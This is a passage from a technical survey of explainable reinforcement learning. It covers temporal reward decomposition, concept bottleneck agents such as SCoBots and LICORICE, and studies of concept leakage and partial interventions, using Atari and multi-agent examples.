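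| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (treasure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

A division by reward component, as Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed, would separate coins from treasure but would not show when either arrives.

Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD) has the network output a row of this kind for every action. The first $N$ numbers are the expected rewards at the next $N$ steps, each already discounted, and the last number is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The numbers add up to the action value for the same reason that reward components do. The agent takes the action whose row has the highest total, so the row determines the choice by construction, which a belief map does not.

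Subtracting one row from the other gives a sound explanation. Going down is ahead by 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 at the first three coins and behind by 2.45 at the last step, for a total lead of 0.26. For their Atari charts, Towers and colleagues divide out the discount, which makes the size of each expected reward easier to read. In the drone example, the same change would give bars of +1, +1, +1 and −3, which sum to zero. Those bars describe the rewards correctly, but they no longer explain the drone's preference for the coins, which comes entirely from discounting.

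To train the network, Towers and colleagues compare each output with its own target. One step later, every future reward is one step closer, so the targets are the next state's outputs shifted along by one place:

$$\text{target}=\big(r,\;\gamma q'_0,\;\gamma q'_1,\;\ldots,\;\gamma q'_{N-2},\;\gamma(q'_{N-1}+q'_N)\big)$$

Here $q'_0$ to $q'_N$ are the outputs for the next action with the highest total. The reward just received goes first in the row, and the last two outputs merge to keep the row the same length.

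The drone's first step towards the coins earns nothing. From the next state, the correct row is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0. Multiplying this row by 0.95 and shifting it one place to the right gives the numbers in the table, which are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and, in the last place, 0.95 × (0.86 + 0) = 0.81. They add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, as the component targets in drQ do.

Each output except the last learns from a different output at the next state, never from itself. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same arrangement, with a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. It reports that learning stays stable because no value function learns from itself, even with function approximation, which includes neural networks. TRD gets only part of this benefit, because its last output still learns from itself and the choice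 of next action depends on all the outputs, including the last.

Long tasks would need very long rows, so Towers and colleagues also let one output cover a group of $w$ consecutive rewards. With two groups of two, the row for the coins becomes 0.95, 1.76, 0.81, and the row for the treasure becomes 0, 0, 3.26. Covering 30 steps takes 30 outputs for single steps but only six for groups of five. Larger groups show less precisely when each reward is expected.

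### A correct total does not fix its parts

A simpler method is to keep the ordinary DQN loss, add up the outputs and train only the total. Towers and colleagues tried this and found that the individual outputs did not converge to the expected rewards. They report the result in a single sentence without figures, but it is unsurprising because many different sets of outputs add up to the same total.

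The five numbers only have to sum to 3.52. The correct row for the coins meets this condition, but so does a row with 3.52 in the first place and zeros after it, and the training signal does not distinguish between them. Because the total is an unweighted sum, its error has the same slope with respect to every output, so each update pushes all the outputs in the same direction by the same amount.

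Suppose the five outputs were free numbers that all started at zero. Training on the total would leave each at about 0.70 for the coins and 0.65 for the treasure. The totals and the drone's choice would be right, but the contrastive chart would show five equal bars of about 0.05 in favour of the coins, although the treasure's true value is far higher at the last step. In a real network, the outputs share weights and start at random values, so the false division would be less even.

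The delivery robot's false battery estimate also came from training only the total. A part's label is meaningful only if the part has its own training target. TRD trains the first output toward the observed reward, the second toward the first output at the next state, and so on. ESP and drQ also give each part its own target.

### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested TRD on the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They used a procedure called QDagger to train new agents, the students, from already trained DQN agents, the teachers. A student first trains for a million steps on its teacher's stored experience, with an additional loss for choosing different actions from the teacher. It then plays the game itself for another four million steps.

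The scores for one training run per game, with 25 single-step rewards in each row, were:

| Game | Teacher | TRD student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The students did slightly better in all three games, but this is weak evidence that TRD improves play, because they also had extra training. A student retrained in the same way without TRD would have been a fairer comparison. In a wider set of runs, repeated three times, varying the number of outputs and the group size did not significantly lower the final scores. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN. The results suggest that dividing the action value by time does little harm to performance in these games.

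Retraining also changes which agent is being explained. A student's row is faithful to the student's choices because the student acts on it, but it describes the teacher only to the extent that the two agents behave alike.

The evidence that the labels are accurate is weaker. Towers and colleagues found that the students' total action values were close to their teachers', but a correct total does not show that its parts are correct. They judged the individual outputs by how well the charts fitted the games. In one Space Invaders state, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which makes sense because it can shoot only periodically. The first two rewards were sharp peaks at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while later ones were spread over several steps.

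The researchers read the height of a peak as the agent's confidence, because training limits each reward to between −1 and 1, and in these games it is usually 0 or 1. Because the heights are averages, two neighbouring steps with 0.5 each could mean that one reward is certain to arrive at one step or the other, or that both steps bring a reward half the time and neither does otherwise.

The charts in the paper cover only 40 steps. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99 and a steady rate of reward, about two-thirds of the action value would come from beyond step 40 and would be combined in the last output. The charts are most useful when two actions have similar long-term futures. In the game Seaquest, for example, firing now instead of waiting raised one bar and lowered a later one, after which the two forecasts converged. The forecast reward was the same either way but came slightly sooner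 if the agent fired. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) later tested in a user study whether summaries of such forecasts help people recognise an agent's goal.

Separate outputs for separate times also let researchers see which parts of the screen affect each output. Towers and colleagues applied a standard heat-map method to Breakout and found that the next-step forecast depended mainly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. Late in another episode, the ball mattered more to the distant forecast, and they could not explain why.

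### Forecasting outcomes for a fixed policy

TRD forecasts only rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends division by time to any outcome a designer can define, including events. It takes a policy as given and predicts an expected future outcome for each step up to a fixed horizon. For an outcome function $f$, the predictions follow from one another:

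$$E_0(s,a)=f(s,a),\qquad E_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,E_{h-1}\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The expected outcome three steps from now is the expected outcome two steps after the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The method learns these predictions with fixed-horizon temporal difference learning, so the target for each prediction comes from the prediction for a horizon one step shorter. This is the same shift as in TRD, but no final output covers all later steps, and the policy stays fixed while the method learns the predictions.

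Temporal Policy Decomposition divides a GVF by time, with one prediction for each future step. For the delivery robot's bypass, it would give the 3, 1 and 2 units of battery separately instead of a discounted total of 5.52. If the outcome is an event, such as meeting an obstruction, each prediction is the probability that the event happens at that step.

The experiments used a version of the taxi task with fuel and traffic, small enough for the predictions to fit in tables. The paper compares the learned predictions with exact values, which tests label accuracy directly and more strictly than judging whether a chart looks plausible. This comparison does not show how accurate the predictions would be with a deep network.

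The agent's policy already exists, and the agent does not use these predictions to choose its actions. The predictions would be just as accurate for a robot that ignored its battery. The value ambiguity theorem does not prevent the method from working, because the method learns from the policy and from experience of the environment rather than inferring the future from action values that have already been learned.

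*TalkToAgent* avoids TRD and Temporal Policy Decomposition on the grounds that both require retraining the agent. Instead, it simulates the most probable future and lists the rewards along it. The objection applies more to TRD, because Temporal Policy Decomposition trains new predictions without changing the policy. Simulation avoids this training when a simulator is available, but showing only the most probable future can hide a risk. In the delivery robot example, the aisle is clear 80% of the time, so the simulation would show a clear aisle, while a forecast of expected outcomes would include the 20% chance of an obstruction.

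## Layers of named concepts between observation and action, 2024 to 2026

Reward components, ESP's predictions and forecasts for each time step all describe the agent's future. Other agents use named concepts that describe the present scene, such as the distance between two objects or whether a door is open. These agents first compute the concepts from an observation, then choose an action using only the concepts.

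### From observation to concepts to action

A concept bottleneck has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the observation into a short list of concepts, and a second function $f$ turns that list into an output. Koh and colleagues proposed the design for image classification in 2020. Their kind of classifier might estimate the colour of a bird's wing before it names the species. In an agent, the output determines the action:

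$$\text{observation}\;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\;\text{concepts}\;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\;\text{action values or action probabilities}$$

The action can depend only on information that $g$ includes in the concepts, just as ESP's combining function can use only its predictions. But ESP computes a separate set of predictions for each action, whereas a concept bottleneck computes one list of concepts for the whole scene. Subtracting one action's concepts from another's therefore always gives zero, and any preference between actions must come from how $f$ treats the same concepts for each action.

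Suppose the delivery robot has a camera and one concept, $c$, which is 1 if the aisle is obstructed and 0 if it is clear. It values the bypass at 8 and the aisle at $9-7c$, so it prefers a clear aisle to the bypass by 1 and the bypass to an obstructed aisle by 6. When the robot takes the bypass, its reason is that the aisle is obstructed, which anyone in the building could check by looking. That reason leaves out what the obstruction would cause, such as a late delivery or a flat battery. Those consequences are reflected only in the number 7, which $f$ learned from reward. In ESP with a discount factor of zero, the combining function likewise has to account for the consequences.

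Many of these agents have no action values. They learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs a probability for each action. A policy that takes the bypass 70% of the time and the aisle 30% ranks the routes but does not forecast their rewards, so there is no difference in value that the parts of a sound explanation could add up to. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO but sketches a version with action values. This version would put the bottleneck inside the value network, so that $Q(s,a)=f(g(s))$ with one output per action, and otherwise train in much the same way.

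### Objects, relations and a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, for Atari games. Earlier bottlenecks mostly described single objects. In a game, the position of the ball relative to the paddle usually matters more than either position alone, so a SCoBot has a second layer for relations:

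1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames, with properties such as their class, size, colour, and current and previous positions.
2. A relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to those objects, such as distance along each axis and speed. This step involves no learning, and a person can add or remove functions.
3. An action selector picks an action from the resulting numbers.

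The selector starts as a small neural network trained with PPO. Because even a small network is hard to read, Delfosse and colleagues then train a decision tree to imitate it. The tree replaces the network and plays the game, whereas imitation trees usually only explain an agent's actions. In one Skiing state, the tree moves the skier right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

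Removing the relations made the trees worse in six of nine games but had a significant effect on the networks in only one. A network can easily subtract one height from another, whereas each branch of a tree compares a single number with a threshold.

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with a deep agent that learned from pixels, training each agent three times, for 20 million frames. For the "guided" SCoBots, they removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added a reward.

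| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The paper concludes that SCoBots at least match deep agents in every game. That is roughly true of the unguided version, but the guided version scores well below them in Boxing. The comparison also favours SCoBots because their object positions came from the game's memory, so they did not have to learn to detect objects from images. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid 5% of objects and added position errors of about 3 pixels. Network-based SCoBots then learned comparable policies in every game except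 Kangaroo.

The deep agents' scores also depend heavily on the version of the games. These results come from a newer version that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. On the older version, the deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far above any score in the table. SCoBots may therefore lead in those two games partly because the deep agents do worse on the newer version.

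In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents' gains come largely from the added rewards. The aim of Kangaroo is to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the unguided agents learned to do that. An agent rewarded for progress towards the joey finished the level. In Skiing, the first added reward depended on the skier's position relative to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After a reward for speed was added, the agent's score was about 83% of the way from random play to a human's. Named concepts made these rewards easy to write, but the deep agents did not receive the added rewards, so the two results are not evidence that the bottleneck itself helps an agent learn.

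### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The unguided SCoBot played well, but its decision tree showed that, in the state Delfosse and colleagues examined, it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so lining up with the opponent was almost the same as lining up with the ball. The ball also flickers on screen, which the researchers think may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

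The SCoBot's action depended on its concepts by construction, and the distance between the paddles was accurate. But the agent relied on that distance, which only happened to correlate with the right concept. Neither its score nor a check of label accuracy would have revealed this problem.

To confirm the finding, the researchers tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in NoEnemy, a modified version in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both SCoBots and deep agents fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents' screens had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that was playing sensibly.

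NoEnemy is an imperfect test because an agent that used the ball properly might also fail when an object it has always seen disappears. Another modified game, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its height no longer follows the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues cite both games as reasons to doubt that the heat maps are faithful or detailed enough.

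The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects, so no relation could involve its paddle, and training a new agent with this narrower bottleneck. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 before, and could also play NoEnemy. Unlike an intervention on a finished agent, this changed what the agent could learn from. Someone could do much the same for a deep agent by painting over the opponent's paddle during training, but they would first have to know that the paddle was the problem, which the researchers had learned from the decision tree.

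### Learning concepts from fewer labels

A program can read object positions directly from an Atari game's memory, but a robot with only a camera needs someone to label its images, and it encounters new kinds of scenes as it improves. Ye and colleagues tested their method, LICORICE, against an earlier concept bottleneck method that Zabounidis and colleagues published in 2023. Across five tasks, LICORICE used between 300 and 5,000 labels per task, while the earlier method used between 1 million and 15 million.

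Spending all the labels at the start would not work well, because an untrained agent sees only a small part of the task. LICORICE therefore divides its budget over several rounds in most tasks. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random 2% or 10% of the states it meets, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It collects 4 or 10 times as many states as it can afford to label.
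2. Five separately trained concept models make predictions for these states, and the labeller receives the states on which they disagree most.
3. The concept predictor trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The concept predictor is then frozen, and the action part learns from reward.

For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of models that give the most common answer. If three of the five models predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For a continuous concept such as speed, disagreement is the variance of the five predictions.

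Freezing the predictor, like using separate training targets in ESP-DQN, prevents reward from distorting a concept to make up for an error elsewhere. The action part also receives only the most probable category of each concept, which leaves less room for leakage. The value network, however, uses image features directly instead of the concepts, because Ye and colleagues thought that concepts alone might miss details that affect the value. This network guides training but does not choose the finished agent's actions.

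The tasks were Cart Pole from images, the Atari games Boxing and Pong, and two small grid worlds, DoorKey and DynamicObstacles. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and in DynamicObstacles, it must avoid moving balls. The table gives rewards as a percentage of what a PPO agent earned when it received the true concepts.

| Task | Labels: LICORICE | Labels: earlier method | Reward with correct labels | Reward with GPT-4o labels |
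|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% |

With the same number of labels, the best simpler strategy reached only 36% in Cart Pole and 89% in DoorKey. Different parts of LICORICE mattered in different tasks. Using a single round cut the reward to 53% in Cart Pole, keeping every state instead of a random sample cut it to 78% in DoorKey, and dropping the disagreement step cut it to 58% in DynamicObstacles.

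The correct labels stand in for human ones but came from the games' code and memory, so the results do not reflect the mistakes that tired people make when labelling.

A high reward also does not show that the concepts are accurate. In Pong, an agent trained with 1,000 labels earned 99% of the reward, although 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. With 5,000 labels, the error fell to 24%, while the reward could barely improve. Many of the errors may be tiny, because Pong's concepts have hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counts as correct.

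Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the labeller with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. It mislabelled 13% of concepts in DynamicObstacles and 30% in DoorKey, but 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. It had particular trouble with motion. In Cart Pole, its mean squared error was 0.01 for the cart's position and the pole's angle, but 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. More labels did not always help. In DynamicObstacles, the reward was 93% with 200 GPT-4o labels and 88% with 300. Newer models may label more accurately, but this would need to be tested.

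### Selecting concepts by their effect on action values

LICORICE needs a list of concepts to start from. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose a short list automatically from a larger bank, which people or a language model can write. A bottleneck agent has to treat two states alike if all their concepts match, so the selected concepts should separate states whose action values differ. The difference between two states is the largest gap for any action:

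$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a\,\lvert Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\rvert$$

The abstraction error $\epsilon$ of a set of concepts is the largest $D$ among the pairs of states that the set fails to separate.

In their example, four numbered states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move one place left or right. Each step that starts in state 1 or 3 earns 1, and other steps earn nothing. The agent may have one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is a multiple of 3". With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible value is 10 in an odd state and 9 in an even one.

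The first concept groups state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The states in each group have the same action values, so $\epsilon$ is 0. The agent stays in odd states and moves from even ones, for an average value of 9.5. The second concept groups states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in state 2, so $\epsilon$ is 1.9. The agent's best option is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, for an average value of about 9.1.

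The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), takes the action values of an existing policy and a sample of states from its play, then solves an optimisation problem to find the best set of at most $k$ concepts. It may count a pair of states as separated only if it has also separated every pair with a larger difference, so it deals with the worst confusions first. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. DRS keeps it manageable by merging states that no concept in the bank can distinguish.

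Raman and colleagues prove that the agent's loss of value in any state is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the agent loses nothing when $\epsilon$ is 0. The bound is a reason to prefer a small $\epsilon$, but it is too loose to be a useful estimate of the loss. For the second concept in the example, the bound is 380, although no value in the task exceeds 10 and the actual loss is never more than 0.9.

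A second version of DRS allows for concept predictors that make mistakes. A predictor preserves a real difference between two states when it is right about both or wrong about both. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Raman and colleagues report that DRS recovered hand-chosen concept sets and matched or exceeded their performance in standard tasks and healthcare settings.

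The Pong finding suggests a limit to this approach. In ordinary play, the height of the opponent's paddle separates almost the same states as the height of the ball. An algorithm that selects concepts by how well they separate action values might therefore choose the paddle instead of the ball, a mistake that a person who knows the rules would not make.

### Concepts in teams of agents

When several agents cooperate for a shared reward, a common approach gives each agent its own action values, based on what it has observed. During training, a mixing network combines these into one joint value, and the shared reward supplies a target only for that joint value. The mixing network must ensure that the joint value is highest when every agent takes the action it values most. After training, the agents can therefore act separately, without the mixing network.

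Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put concepts inside the mixing network. Their method, CMQ, uses the state of the whole game to estimate the probability $p_k$ that each of 16 concepts is present. It also combines the agents' values in two ways for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent:

$$\hat{Q}_k=p_k\tilde{Q}_k^{+}+(1-p_k)\tilde{Q}_k^{-},\qquad Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_k\alpha_k\hat{Q}_k+f(s)$$

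The weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much the concept counts in the current state. If the two combinations are 6 and 2, a probability of 0.1 gives $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$.

Ge and colleagues suggest that an expert who knows the concept is present could overwrite the 0.1 with 1, which would raise the result to 6. This would change the joint value but not what any agent does, because after training each agent acts on its own values, without the mixing network. Like the reward components in SAC-D's critic, CMQ's concepts are not used to choose actions after training. The paper describes interventions but reports no results from them.

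CMQ's concepts also lack names, so a reader can see that a concept has a probability of 0.9 but not what it represents. The abstract calls the concepts supervised, but the training loss only compares the joint value with its target and uses no concept labels. For their main illustration, the researchers picked an active concept at random and compared each agent's contribution with that agent's health and distance from the enemy.

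Ge and colleagues report that in StarCraft II battles, CMQ improved on the average win rate of leading methods by nearly 20% on the hardest maps, though on one of those maps it did not beat every one of them.

*Escaping Local Views*, or ELV (Sun, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), from an overlapping group, moves the concepts into each agent's own action values. Each agent summarises its history in 16 slots of 16 numbers each, takes a weighted sum of the slots, and computes its action values from that sum with a linear function. One part of each weight reflects how relevant the slot is to the team's situation, and the other reflects how it combines with the other agents' slots. Because there is no other route to the action values, the slots determine the choice by construction.

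ELV names the slots only after training. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the agent's observation from the slots. Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as one enemy or the agent's own state. They then match each part to a different slot in the way that maximizes the total effect. On a map with three allies and five enemies, this named 11 of the 16 slots, including "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "movement direction". The other five have no name but still contribute to the action values.

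The matching produces a tidy list even if the slots overlap, so the list alone is weak evidence that each slot has one meaning. A heat map of the effects, which the researchers describe as having clear blocks, is better evidence. Even a well-matched name is less informative than a concept in LICORICE. "Enemy unit 1 tracking" identifies the slot's subject but not what its 16 numbers mean, so nobody can check whether those numbers are right.

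ELV had higher win rates than QMIX, a standard method whose mixing network it reuses, and won more than 90% of battles on one of the hardest maps. The concepts may not be the main reason for these results. ELV also rewards agents for reaching situations whose next concepts are hard to predict, and without this bonus its agents got stuck in poor strategies on that map. The published equations also compute each agent's weights from the whole team's concepts, apparently during play as well as training, while QMIX agents have no such shared information.

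### Answers and scores outside the choice of action

Some systems produce named quantities without making the action depend on them. Zakershahrak's grid-world network of November 2025 has query-specific modules, which handle different kinds of question in separate parts of the network. The control output does not have to pass through the answers, so a badly chosen question cannot deprive the agent of information it needs, but even an accurate answer may not be a reason for the action.

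An ordinary reward model gives a piece of text one score, which developers use to train a language model or to choose between finished answers. A concept-based reward model first rates the text for qualities such as correctness or helpfulness, then combines the ratings. These ratings can show why one answer scored higher than another. But the reward model does not choose actions, so its ratings do not explain how the language model came to write the text.

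### Labels, lost reward and missing concepts

SCoBots and LICORICE need someone to define every concept in advance and supply its correct values. CMQ and ELV need no labels, but people have to work out afterwards what the concepts mean and may not succeed. DRS reduces the work of choosing concepts, but someone must still provide the concept bank, and the method needs an existing policy with usable action values.

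The loss of performance is harder to compare because the studies use different reference points. LICORICE's percentages are relative to an agent that received the true concepts, so they measure the loss from having few labels, not from the bottleneck itself. In Cart Pole and Pong, the reference agent reached the maximum score, so the bottleneck caused no loss there. In Boxing, it scored 86 out of 100, and some of the missing points could be due to the choice of concepts. SCoBots are compared with a deep agent, but that agent had to learn from pixels.

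A long list of concepts reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it takes more computing. Ten objects form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and a SCoBot may compute several relations for each pair. Unguided SCoBots took 12.5 hours to train on average, compared with 10.8 for the deep agents and 7.6 for guided SCoBots. In Seaquest, the unguided version took 25 hours.

Some information does not fit any of the available concepts. Delfosse and colleagues note that their objects and relations cannot describe a maze, and an agent needs that information to play Ms. Pac-Man. The 2023 method from Zabounidis and colleagues has an optional channel that carries unnamed information past the concepts to the part that chooses the action. This can make up for a missing concept, but SCoBots leave the channel out because the concepts would no longer account for everything that affects the action.

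Removing too many concepts can also hurt performance, which may be why guidance lowered the SCoBot's score in Boxing from 97.1 to 69.0. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions, speeds and velocities, among other things, so the guided agent had its opponent's current position but apparently not its direction of movement.

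## Tests of whether the named quantities decide the action

A concept bottleneck forces an agent to choose actions using its concepts, but the number that represents each concept can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. If this leakage influences the choice, an explanation that cites the concept gives the wrong reason, even though the agent did use that number.

### How a yes can carry a second message

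Suppose the delivery robot has one concept, the probability that the aisle is obstructed, and people read anything above 0.5 as yes. If training on reward can adjust the concept predictor, the predictor could learn to output 0.71 for an obstructed aisle when the bypass is dry and 0.79 when the bypass is wet. The next layer assigns the bypass a value of 8 if the number is below 0.75 and 4 if it is above. It assigns an obstructed aisle a value of 5, because the robot can wait for it to clear.

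The robot takes the bypass when the value for "obstructed" is 0.71 and waits at the aisle when it is 0.79. A reader sees "obstructed" both times and cannot tell that the wet floor made the difference. Checking the concept's accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because every "yes" is correct.

Correcting the concept can make the choice worse. On a dry day, a person who sees the obstruction might overwrite 0.71 with the true value, 1. Because 1 is above 0.75, the robot then acts as if the bypass were wet and waits when it should have gone round.

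### Measuring and reducing leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two scores from earlier work. The score for task leakage compares what the predicted concept $\hat{c}$ and the true concept $c$ reveal about the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{task leakage}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat{c};y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the robot, $y$ is the best route. Suppose the aisle is obstructed half the time and, independently, the bypass is wet half the time. If a clear aisle is always the best route, the bypass is best a quarter of the time, so $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the aisle is obstructed removes 0.31 bits. Knowing the leaky number removes all 0.81, so its score is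 (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

Inter-concept leakage is the same kind of excess information, but between two concepts. If the robot also had a concept for a wet floor, the decimals of the obstruction concept would partly reveal the wet-floor concept's value, even though obstructions and wet floors are unrelated.

Moreau and colleagues penalize task leakage during training. They estimate the mutual information with a smooth curve fitted to the data, so that training can reduce it gradually. In news articles with photographs, they found that poorly predicted concepts had more task leakage, and that concepts with more task leakage tended to have more inter-concept leakage. They report that their full method, which also changes the final layer, greatly reduces leakage while matching the accuracy of models without a bottleneck.

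In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the total information that the concepts keep about the input. They report less leakage and consistently better performance, but their accuracy results are mixed. One version of the penalty raised a standard model's accuracy on bird photographs from 70.8% to 72.7%, but lowered another model's accuracy on a set of animal photographs from 88.4% to 87.6%.

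A simpler remedy is to train the final layer on the true concepts, so that it never learns to use the decimals. According to Moreau and colleagues, this independent training tends to minimise leakage but performs worse on the task. Passing on only a yes or no also removes the decimals, but a predictor trained on the task could still give a wrong answer where the error improves task performance. These results all come from classifiers and may not apply to agents, whose choices affect what they observe next.

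### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a classifier with no concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles unless the missing information reaches its final layer some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model must keep the information that the task needs and the concepts lack (sufficiency), and each concept's own information must stay in the part that a person would overwrite (localisation). To encourage both, training adds a loss that measures the task error when every concept is set to its true value.

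The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the added loss, the average overlap was 2.0.

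This is good evidence that a leaky classifier can use its named concepts much as a non-leaky one does. But the unnamed numbers probably account for much of the gain in accuracy, and many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. An explanation of an agent's action would need a bar showing the combined contribution of everything unnamed. If that contribution determined which of two actions the agent chose, the named bars would not explain the choice.

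Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model's predictions can be only partly explained, so one might as well use the more accurate model. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the task, but the non-leaky model has an advantage when the aim is to explain the model's own calculation, because its answer follows entirely from its concepts even when the answer is wrong.

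Some critics also worry that leakage encourages shortcuts, in which a model relies on something that merely correlates with the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. The Pong agent supports this view, since it took a shortcut by following its opponent's paddle even though its concepts were accurate.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

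A person who oversees a model with hundreds of concepts will correct only a few of them. Suppose the robot estimates its delay by adding the queue in the aisle to the wait at the door. The true figures are 4 and 2 minutes, but it predicts 6 and 0, so the errors cancel and the total is right. Correcting only the queue makes the total 4, which is wrong. Correcting both makes it 6 again. A loss computed only with every concept corrected would not penalize this error.

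In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (October 2026) define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the resulting rise in the model's average task loss. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. This can happen because the final layer may have learned to combine the predicted concepts, including their errors, with unnamed information, and a correction changes only the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the co-authors, had already noted that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections unless the final layer is also suitably trained.

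To measure how common the harm is, Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss from the June paper, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average result. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

Their remedy is a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the result worse:

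$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Adding this loss lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average worst rise in task loss during the corrections, already small at 0.0054, fell to 0.0004. In both the bird data and synthetic data, harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task needed.

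Neither study tested agents. For an agent, the result of a correction also depends on the states the new action leads to, so the harm from a correction could grow or disappear over the rest of an episode.

### Whether ESP's separate targets prevent leakage

The robot in the leakage example encoded information about the wet floor in the decimals of its concept predictions because training for reward had shaped its concept predictor. ESP-DQN removes this incentive by training each prediction only on its own target.

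The combining function, however, learns from the predictions as they are, errors included. Suppose imperfect training leaves the network overestimating battery use by 0.1 on wet floors. If wet floors also tend to reduce reward, the combining function can learn to treat the extra 0.1 as a sign of a wet floor. Some concept classifiers similarly train a final layer on the output of a finished concept predictor. Galliamov and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that concepts trained this way still tend to carry extra information about the input.

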